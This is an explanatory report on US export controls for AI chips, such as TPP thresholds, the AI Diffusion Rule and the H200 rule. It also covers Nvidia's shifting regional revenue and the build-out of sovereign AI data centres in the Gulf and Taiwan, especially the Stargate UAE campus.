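# AI data centres in the Gulf and Taiwan after US chip export controls on China

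## What are AI chips, export controls and sovereign AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) data centres are buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors, along with the power supply, cooling and networks that keep them running. Companies use them to develop AI models and to run those models for customers. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading processors, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. From 2025, governments and state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Taiwan announced large purchases of the same processors for data centres on their own soil. Judging whether the restrictions led to these purchases requires some knowledge of the chips, the US law that governs them, and the term "sovereign AI", which both buyers and sellers use for these projects.

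### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2024). People also call these chips accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original purpose). US export rules also cover tensor processing units, neural processors and several other designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those rules, put these designs in the same category as GPUs in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

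An AI model mostly repeats one small calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, an enormous number of times. Its behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that in training, developers feed large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the results. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic but doesn't change the weights. AI chips are good at both because they perform a great many of these calculations at once.

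A single chip cannot hold a large model. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes, so storing it takes 25 H100s. Training needs more memory for intermediate results, and one machine would take far too long to work through the data. Developers therefore split the job across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. The connections matter almost as much as the processors. Each H100 has a direct link to its neighbours that carries 900 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia says up to 256 of the chips can share a network of such links. Larger clusters add another layer of networking. The need for fast connections is the main reason for putting so many chips on one site.

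In this report, "frontier compute" means clusters large and modern enough to train or serve the most capable models of their day, a threshold that keeps rising. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year.

### Chips, TPP and megawatts

Computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large clusters use so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep buyers from getting the chips, and computing output can be measured. It is measured in several units, and announcements about the Gulf and Taiwan switch between them.

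A count of chips is the simplest, but it means little without the model name, since each generation does more than the last. US regulators therefore use total processing performance, or TPP, which is a property of the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add calculations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations in their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, the regulator adds up the results. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the regulator uses the highest TPP.

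The University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. The export rules exclude the gain from this shortcut, so the figure halves to 1,979 trillion. This datasheet figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

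The main control threshold is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. A second threshold covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have a high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the thresholds, a ratio based on the 1,600 figure.

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not its memory. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 is better for inference than the H100 because it has more and better memory, but the two have the same processor and therefore the same TPP.

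Megawatts measure the electricity a site can draw. Data centre developers like this unit because they must secure land and power years before they know which chips they will install. It is the least precise of the measures. Newer chips do more computation per megawatt than older ones, and Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. An announcement in megawatts also describes only a building and its power supply, and the chips may be installed later or not at all.

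### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for the US chip export controls. Under the Act, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, decides which exports need a licence, and investigates violations, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to exports from the United States, "re-exports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. An export licence is the government's permission for one of these movements.

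An exporter has to check the item first, then the destination, the end user and the end use. For AI chips, the TPP thresholds largely determine whether the item is controlled. The item-based controls exclude chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres, including much consumer hardware.

The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Places in groups A:5 and A:6 get easier treatment. Countries go into D:1 over national security concerns, D:4 over the spread of missile technology, and D:5 if they are under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. A country can belong to several groups, and since late 2023 the rule for the most powerful data-centre chips has applied to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries that are not also in A:5 or A:6. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's list of these countries includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, but not Taiwan.

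Export controls also depend on who the end user is, because a Chinese company can open a subsidiary almost anywhere. Under a rule BIS adopted in November 2023, a buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Under end-use controls, an exporter who knows that a chip will serve certain purposes, such as some military ones, may need a licence even if the item and destination alone would not require it. BIS stressed these "catch-all" controls for chips that train AI models in a May 2025 policy statement, described in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

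Exporters that need a licence may still be granted one. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the rules specify whether reviewers should favour approval or denial. Under the 2023 rule, an application to send H100s to Riyadh carried a presumption of approval if the recipient was a Saudi company and a presumption of denial if it was a Chinese company's subsidiary. In Taipei, a Taiwanese company's location did not trigger a licence requirement for the chips, but a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence.

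Export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, because chips such as the H100 are made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US software or technology. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule also covers items from a plant whose equipment is itself such a product. The US government can therefore regulate a chip that goes from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States.

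### The controls from 2022 to May 2025

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first controls on AI chip exports to China, together with controls on the machines that make advanced chips. It cited concerns about weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance. Under the rule, the Gulf states could still buy the chips without a licence.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a measure called total processing performance (TPP) and tightened the thresholds, having found that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. It also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to the wider set of D-group countries, including those in the Gulf. As its reason, BIS cited diversion, the unauthorised movement of controlled chips to another buyer or country, in this case onward to China. Gulf governments, unlike Taiwan, thus came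 under chip licensing as a by-product of the policy on China, well before they announced the projects of 2025.

In 2024 BIS loosened the system for some buyers and tightened it for others. In October it began letting data centres that passed a single security review receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In December it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips depend on.

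The most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, then eased it by country. Perkins Coie sorts the countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could generally receive chips there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, where the presumption of denial remained. All other countries were in Tier 2, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, alongside Switzerland and Poland.

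The rule capped the chips that a Tier 2 country could import under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027 at a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips could also arrive through other routes. The table converts TPP to H100s at 15,832 TPP per H100.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
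| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap, with security assurances from the government | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" data-centre company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Each approved national company had a separate allowance in each country, which did not count towards the country cap. A Gulf state with one or two such companies could therefore have gone far past 50,000 chips, if BIS had approved them. BIS set the allowance to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Approved companies from Tier 1 could install chips in Tier 2 without a fixed TPP limit, as long as they kept no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% in Tier 2 overall. American companies also had to keep at least half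 in the United States. A large American cloud company could have built a great deal in the Gulf on those terms. The rule would have most restricted local buyers without approved status that wanted big clusters of their own.

None of these limits was ever enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). In the press release announcing this, Commerce also said it planned to rescind the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and several US partners had protested against the rule.

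The decision removed the prospect of a cap, but the trade in AI chips remained restricted. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS has since confirmed that the 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents stayed in force throughout. The status of other controls was less clear, because the AI Diffusion Rule had already rewritten the text of the regulations and officials had merely stopped applying it. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026. The repealing rule also restored the older licence requirements for D-group countries, kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, and put new limits on remote access, the renting of computing power over a network. By then BIS had also issued narrower rules, one in January 2026 that moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review and one in July 2026 for named recipients in the UAE.

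### Two meanings of sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" usually refers to AI infrastructure, data and models that a state owns, hosts or directs. Owning, hosting and directing give a state quite different degrees of control, and companies that sell chips use the term for different purposes than governments that buy them.

Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" as a sales category. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a map from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation of the company's involvement in sovereign AI efforts around the world, under a line about nations "awakening to the imperative" of producing AI with their own infrastructure. Other companies sell "sovereign" clouds and language models. In this usage, a project counts as sovereign because of who the customer is or where the equipment is located, regardless of who can switch the system off, who writes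 its software or whose permission the owner needs.

Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe several policy aims. Yew and colleagues sort these using political scientist Stephen Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside interference, and recognition by other states. European plans for "sovereign clouds" that keep data inside the EU belong to the first kind. Canada presents its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy as a way to stay competitive. South Korea and Taiwan are motivated partly by how language models built abroad answer politically charged questions. South Koreans objected, for example, when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed with Japan. France has sought partners outside its traditional alliances, including the UAE, for shared AI infrastructure.

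A purchase can serve one of these aims and contribute little to another. Installing chips in a domestic data centre helps a government keep its citizens' data in the country, but does less to make it independent of the United States. Some of the scholars Yew and colleagues cite argue that "sovereign" products hide a continuing reliance on American firms. Export law lends some support to that argument, though how much control a host state lacks is open to dispute. The EAR cover transfers within a country as well as shipments into it, so a Gulf company that has bought chips and installed them at home may still need a US licence to transfer them to another company in the same country.

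## Did the loss of the Chinese market push Nvidia towards the Gulf and Taiwan?

In April 2025 a new US licence requirement cut off most of Nvidia's AI chip sales to China, and within six weeks the company had announced large projects in the Gulf and Taiwan. Nvidia's accounts give little support to the idea that it was replacing its Chinese buyers with new ones there, though the timing suggests it. American customers made up for the lost Chinese revenue almost at once, and by 2026 Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers.

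### The H20 and the announcements of May 2025

Nvidia made the H20 for China after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The chip belonged to the same generation as the H100 but had far less processing power, with a TPP of about 2,400 against the H100's 15,800. That kept it under the limits, so Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies without a licence.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported the cost seven weeks later, in its results for the quarter to 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter, but took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had promised to buy. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. The leftover stock was hard to sell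 elsewhere, since buyers outside China had little reason to want a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet an export limit.

President Trump toured the Gulf in mid-May. Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, announced a partnership with Nvidia while he was in Riyadh. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the UAE used the same tour to unveil a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. On 19 May Nvidia announced an AI supercomputer in Taiwan with the manufacturer Foxconn and the Taiwanese government.

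The H20 restriction probably didn't start these projects, because five weeks is very little time to plan a 5-gigawatt campus, though it may have made Nvidia keener to close the deals. Nvidia was also promoting sovereign AI to its investors in 2024, when its Chinese business was still growing. In Nvidia's *Segment Information*, revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled from $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025. Nvidia might have sold more there without the 2022 and 2023 controls, but it had not yet lost the Chinese market that the Gulf and Taiwan supposedly replaced.

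Washington began to license some H20 sales again in August 2025, but by then Chinese companies were buying very few. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" that quarter, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

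### Nvidia's revenue by region

The table shows Nvidia's revenue in billions of dollars, by the location of the direct customer's headquarters. "China" includes Hong Kong. The last column divides the same total by business line instead, and shows the line that includes sovereign customers along with many others.

| Quarter ending | China | Taiwan | United States | All other countries | Total | Line that includes sovereign customers |
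|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 25.7 | 1.1 | 44.1 | 16.9 |
| July 2025 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 32.9 | 1.0 | 46.7 | 16.9 |
| October 2025 and January 2026, added together | 6.0 | 25.8 | 91.0 | 2.3 | 125.1 | 36.2 |
| April 2026 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 63.8 | 1.3 | 81.6 | 32.2 |
| July 2026 | 7.9 | 27.0 | 60.1 | 1.3 | 96.2 | 40.3 |
| October 2026 | no split in the results release | | | | 115.8 | about 47 |

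In the first full quarter after the H20 restriction, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.7 billion, but its revenue from American customers rose by $7.2 billion, so total revenue kept growing. By the quarter to July 2026, total revenue was $52 billion higher than in the quarter to April 2025. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $34 billion of the increase and those in Taiwan for $19 billion. "All other countries", which includes the whole of the Gulf, added $0.2 billion.

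Nvidia sorts its revenue by where the direct buyer is headquartered, so the table does not show that the Gulf bought almost nothing or that Taiwan was in the middle of an enormous building boom. Nvidia (2026) warns in its filing for the July quarter that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere else. A Gulf data centre company will often buy finished servers from a manufacturer. If that manufacturer is Dell, the chips count as American revenue, and if it is Foxconn, they count as Taiwanese. The "other" column therefore shows only that companies headquartered in the Gulf buy little from Nvidia directly.

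Revenue figures based on where customers are headquartered are most misleading for Taiwan, where many of the world's AI servers come from. Nvidia estimates that in the year to January 2026, 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Its total revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was $42.3 billion. Even if all of that was for data centres, the remaining 24% would be only about $10 billion. That amount covers every end customer outside the United States and Europe, including those in Japan and the Gulf, so Taiwan's own purchases must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

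The figures can be misleading. In the July 2026 quarter, for example, Taiwanese revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while American revenue fell. Nvidia doesn't explain the change, but most likely more of the chips for American data centres went through Taiwanese server makers.

The Chinese figure, by contrast, overstates Nvidia's AI business in China. Revenue from customers headquartered in China was $7.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter, about double the figure a year earlier. But Nvidia reports that shipments to China of its Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200, were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The company doesn't break down the other $7 billion. It may include gaming cards, and chips that Chinese manufacturers build into machines for buyers abroad.

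Older figures are even worse, because until the middle of 2025 Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing location, the place where it sent the invoice. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 listed Singapore as its second-largest market, with $23.7 billion or 18% of revenue. Nvidia explained in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

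Nvidia later recalculated that year's revenue by where its customers were headquartered, and those outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $4.4 billion. At least $19 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore must therefore have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. The recalculation also raised China's figure from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, so the figures based on billing location had missed almost a third of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies. They had also made Singapore look like a much larger AI market than it was.

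### What sovereign customers bought

Nvidia doesn't publish quarterly revenue from sovereign customers. It counts most of them in its "AI Clouds, Industrial, and Enterprise" line, which it defines as covering AI data centres "across industries and countries". That line also includes companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, along with ordinary businesses and AI developers that build their own data centres. Revenue in the line nearly tripled between the quarters ending in April 2025 and October 2026, but Nvidia's total revenue grew almost as fast.

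Nvidia occasionally gives figures for its sovereign revenue on calls with investors. In August 2025 Kress said the company was on course for more than $20 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. Nvidia's total revenue for the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion, so $20 billion would have been around 9% of it.

Very little of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 can have come from the two main Gulf buyers. According to Hancock, the US Commerce Department didn't authorise chip exports to Humain and to G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the campus there, until 19 November 2025, about two months before the fiscal year ended. Nvidia's sovereign business was growing quickly, but mostly in other countries.

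Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and machine-assisted translation of Nvidia's November 2026 call, gives a more recent figure. It reports that revenue from sovereign and "physical" AI (the latter mainly robots and vehicles) grew nearly threefold over the year, but gives no dollar amount. Kress attributed the latest quarter's growth in the wider business line mainly to rental companies and to AI developers that had started building their own data centres.

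The approved exports were also too small to make up for the revenue Nvidia lost in China. Commerce authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips for each of the two companies. Assuming Nvidia earns $50,000 per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the full 70,000 would bring in $3.5 billion. It would have to earn more than $80,000 per chip for the two approvals together to match the fall in its Chinese revenue in a single quarter.

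The announced purchases are much larger. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. At the same assumed price, they would bring in $30 billion, more than Nvidia's best year in China. These purchases could replace Nvidia's lost Chinese sales if they happen. The definite plans so far are smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips, with the first phase due to start before the end of the year.

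### Which buyer a Gulf order displaces

Revenue figures alone cannot show whether one sale replaced another. That also depends on whether Nvidia had chips to spare.

An AI chip contains a processor mounted next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory and joined to them with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. If packaging or memory runs short, Nvidia cannot raise its output however many customers it finds.

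Several signs of such a shortage appeared in 2026. In February, Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* forecast that supply constraints would hold back sales of gaming chips. In August, Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" on its data-centre systems and said it had raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. Eastmoney reported that by November the commitments had reached $390 billion and the company was adding packaging suppliers. Kress said on the same call that some customers were renewing rentals of the older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price.

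Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, so its general remarks deserve some caution. Its purchase commitments are better evidence because the company may lose a great deal of money if it is wrong about demand. Rising rents for old chips also point to a shortage, since rents normally fall as newer models arrive.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips per quarter. Chinese customers want 20, and later Gulf customers also want 20. Nvidia fills both orders in full and sells the rest to Americans, who want 70 chips in one case and 110 in another.

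| | Americans want 70 (spare capacity) | Americans want 110 (shortage) |
|---|---|---|
| China open, no Gulf orders | US 70, China 20; total 90 | US 80, China 20; total 100 |
| China closed, no Gulf orders | US 70; total 70 | US 100; total 100 |
| China closed, Gulf orders 20 | US 70, Gulf 20; total 90 | US 80, Gulf 20; total 100 |

If Nvidia has spare capacity, it loses 20 sales when the Chinese market closes and regains them in the Gulf. Nvidia then has a strong reason to look for Gulf buyers, and it is fair to say that they replaced the Chinese ones. If chips are in short supply, Nvidia loses no sales when China closes, because American customers who were waiting buy the chips. Gulf buyers then get 20 chips that would have gone to American customers, and Nvidia still sells 100.

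Both cases partly applied in the spring of 2025. Nvidia was left with finished H20s that it couldn't easily sell elsewhere, which explains the $4.5 billion charge. The Gulf projects didn't help clear that stock because they were for newer chips. Future production was easier to redirect. Packaging capacity that Nvidia no longer needed for H20s could go to other products, though the memory was not always interchangeable. By 2026 Nvidia's situation was much closer to the shortage case, and a chip sent to Abu Dhabi would most likely otherwise have gone to an American buyer.

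One important exception is when a customer isn't ready to use the chips it has ordered. Data centres also need land, electricity and money, and Nvidia lists all of these as possible limits on its growth. According to Eastmoney, the company charges uniform prices and gives priority to customers whose sites are ready and whose funding is in place. If an American customer is still waiting for a power connection, a Gulf customer with a finished building can take its chips without delaying anyone. It is unclear how often this happens because Nvidia doesn't publish its waiting list.

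### The H200 rule of January 2026

US officials had the same supply problem in mind when they partly reopened the Chinese market. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, or how fast it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

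Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of around 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which controls begin, and the H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Washington had restricted nine months earlier.

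To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, and that it won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there. BIS measures both amounts in TPP. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, the limit for China would be 500,000.
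- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips on American soil before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- **Users.** The chips may not go to military users or serve military purposes. The exporter must also tell BIS about planned remote users in China and seven other places, and describe how the buyer will screen its customers.

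The supply certification is evidence against the idea that Nvidia needed new buyers for leftover chips. BIS worried that sales to China would take production away from Americans, which only makes sense if capacity was short.

The rule applied to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but not for the same chips in Dubai, so the rule gave Chinese companies no new reason to put their own chips in the Gulf.

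The testing requirement also triggers a 25% tariff under a separate US measure, because the chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Asian factories to China. The tariff on a chip with an import value of $20,000 would be $5,000. Nvidia reports that it hasn't been able to pass any of this on to its customers and doesn't expect to.

The US government licensed what Nvidia calls "small amounts" of H200s for particular Chinese customers. The Chinese government then restricted the purchases, and by July 2026 Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. Nvidia says these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or less than $890 million. It does not disclose how many chips were licensed, permitted by Beijing or shipped, but at an assumed $25,000 each, that revenue would represent fewer than 36,000 chips. Nvidia also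 took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of the fiscal year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

Nvidia has since stopped planning around these sales to China. Its revenue forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). US controls caused the sudden loss of sales in April 2025, but by 2026 US permission was no longer enough to restore them, because Beijing's restrictions and competition from Chinese-made chips kept them small.

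### Who wanted the projects

If Gulf and Taiwanese orders didn't simply replace Chinese ones, the separate motives of Nvidia, the host governments and Washington could explain them. The evidence is stronger for some of these motives than for others.

Nvidia did look for new buyers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had been the public face of its campaign to sell sovereign AI and knew Gulf leaders personally. But there is no evidence that losing China was the main reason for this campaign, which began before Nvidia lost that market.

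Nvidia also had a motive that would have existed without export controls. In the quarter to July 2026, it earned about half its revenue from public cloud companies and the largest consumer internet firms. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. Nvidia has good reason to want more customers even when it is short of chips, because its largest buyers may need it less in a few years.

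Nvidia has also backed this aim financially. In 2026 it began promising selected AI cloud companies that it would rent computing power from them if they could not find enough other customers, so that they could afford to buy more of its chips. It said these companies would serve sovereign customers, among others. Its rental commitments had reached $36 billion by July.

The host governments' interest in AI also predates the H20 restriction. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. BIS evidently expected such demand, since the AI Diffusion Rule allowed for very large national data-centre companies. Taiwan's concern about the output of foreign-built language models on political questions was unrelated to Nvidia's sales in China.

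This evidence shows that the governments wanted AI capacity, but it doesn't explain why so many Gulf announcements came in May 2025. US policy explains the timing better than the loss of H20 sales to China does. Gulf buyers had needed licences for the most powerful chips since late 2023, and BIS dropped the planned country caps in the same week as Trump's tour. Some buyers may have been waiting for permission.

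Washington's role is clearest in the timing of its approvals. On 19 November 2025 Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum, and the Commerce Department authorised the chips for Humain and G42 a few hours later. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the two companies' deals with Nvidia "sit on government-to-government agreements that were already in place". This is good evidence that the approvals were part of diplomacy, but weaker evidence that Washington set out to bind the Gulf states to American technology, since a government might time an approval to suit a state visit without asking for much in return. The conditions attached to the licences are a better guide to whether Washington had that aim.

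Taiwanese companies, by contrast, could buy the same chips for use in Taiwan without a licence, so Washington could not have bound Taiwan by withholding approval. The argument that Taiwan replaced China is also weak, because most of the revenue listed under Taiwan in Nvidia's accounts is for servers that end up in other countries.

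## What is being built in the United Arab Emirates?

The main project in the UAE is a campus outside Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. By December 2026 the developer had finished two buildings there, with room for 200 megawatts of computing, or 4% of the planned capacity. Engineers were still preparing the buildings for use.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and then operate with American companies. A week later, G42, OpenAI and several partners announced the first project on the site, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and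 the Japanese investor SoftBank. Some accounts use "Stargate UAE" for the whole campus, which is five times larger than the cluster.

Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is building the cluster in five phases. In October 2025 its chief executive said the company aimed to finish all five within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The partners had promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, narrowed this to the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June 2026 the date had moved to the end of that year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

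Khazna announced in December 2026 that it had completed the two buildings for this phase. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and networks before normal operation. Khazna was preparing to start the next phase. Its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, was almost ready to hand over, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

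*The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE's embassy in Washington, gives a much higher figure of 500 megawatts for the capacity coming online at the campus in 2026. Khazna's finished buildings there total 200 megawatts, and adding Ajman brings that to only 300.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres, listed the running capacity as zero on 18 November 2026. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* relies on a satellite image from a year earlier, so the zero is an estimate based on the construction schedule. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, somewhat earlier than Khazna's target.

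The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. After Iranian attacks on Gulf infrastructure in 2026, officials began planning to spread the later phases across the country, sources told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

| Part of the plan | Target date | State in early December 2026 | Cost |
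|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 2026 | Buildings complete, commissioning under way | $7.6 billion (Epoch AI) |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | January 2028 (Epoch AI) to October 2028 (Khazna) | Preparations for the second phase | $30 billion (The Straits Times) to $37.9 billion (Epoch AI) |
| Remaining 4 GW | None in the 2025 announcement | Talks with tenants, layout under review | No figure in the 2025 announcement |

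If the remaining 4 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, the whole campus would cost between $150 billion and $190 billion. Most of that would be spent on chips. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the first phase's chips, about 100,000 of them, would cost $5 billion of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the phase. A finished building without chips therefore represents a fairly small part of the investment.

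### How many chips the UAE has

Nvidia is supplying its GB300 systems for Stargate UAE. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts (Gulf Today, 2025). At that rate, 200 megawatts can power around 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The table applies the same rate to the chip numbers that US and Emirati officials have discussed, approved or announced.

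| Stage | Chips | Power they would draw |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed imports for the whole UAE, per year | 500,000 | 970 MW |
| G42's reported share, per year | 100,000 | 190 MW |
| Licensed for G42 in November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 68 MW |
| Delivered by May 2026 | a "first batch" of undisclosed size | unknown |
| In service at the campus in early December 2026 | none announced | none announced |

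In May 2025 the Trump administration was still negotiating a deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027, according to Fortune (2025). G42 would get a fifth of them, according to early reports cited by EnterpriseAM. These figures were possible ceilings on imports, and companies still needed licences for the shipments.

The November 2025 licence covered far fewer chips, only 35,000. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) describes them as enough for the first phase, but by TrendForce's estimate they would use only a third of that phase's 200 megawatts. The remaining capacity may be for chips that American companies import under their own licences, or G42 may plan to fill it later. Since July 2026, BIS has allowed named organisations in the UAE to receive chips without individual licences, so 35,000 may no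 longer be the limit.

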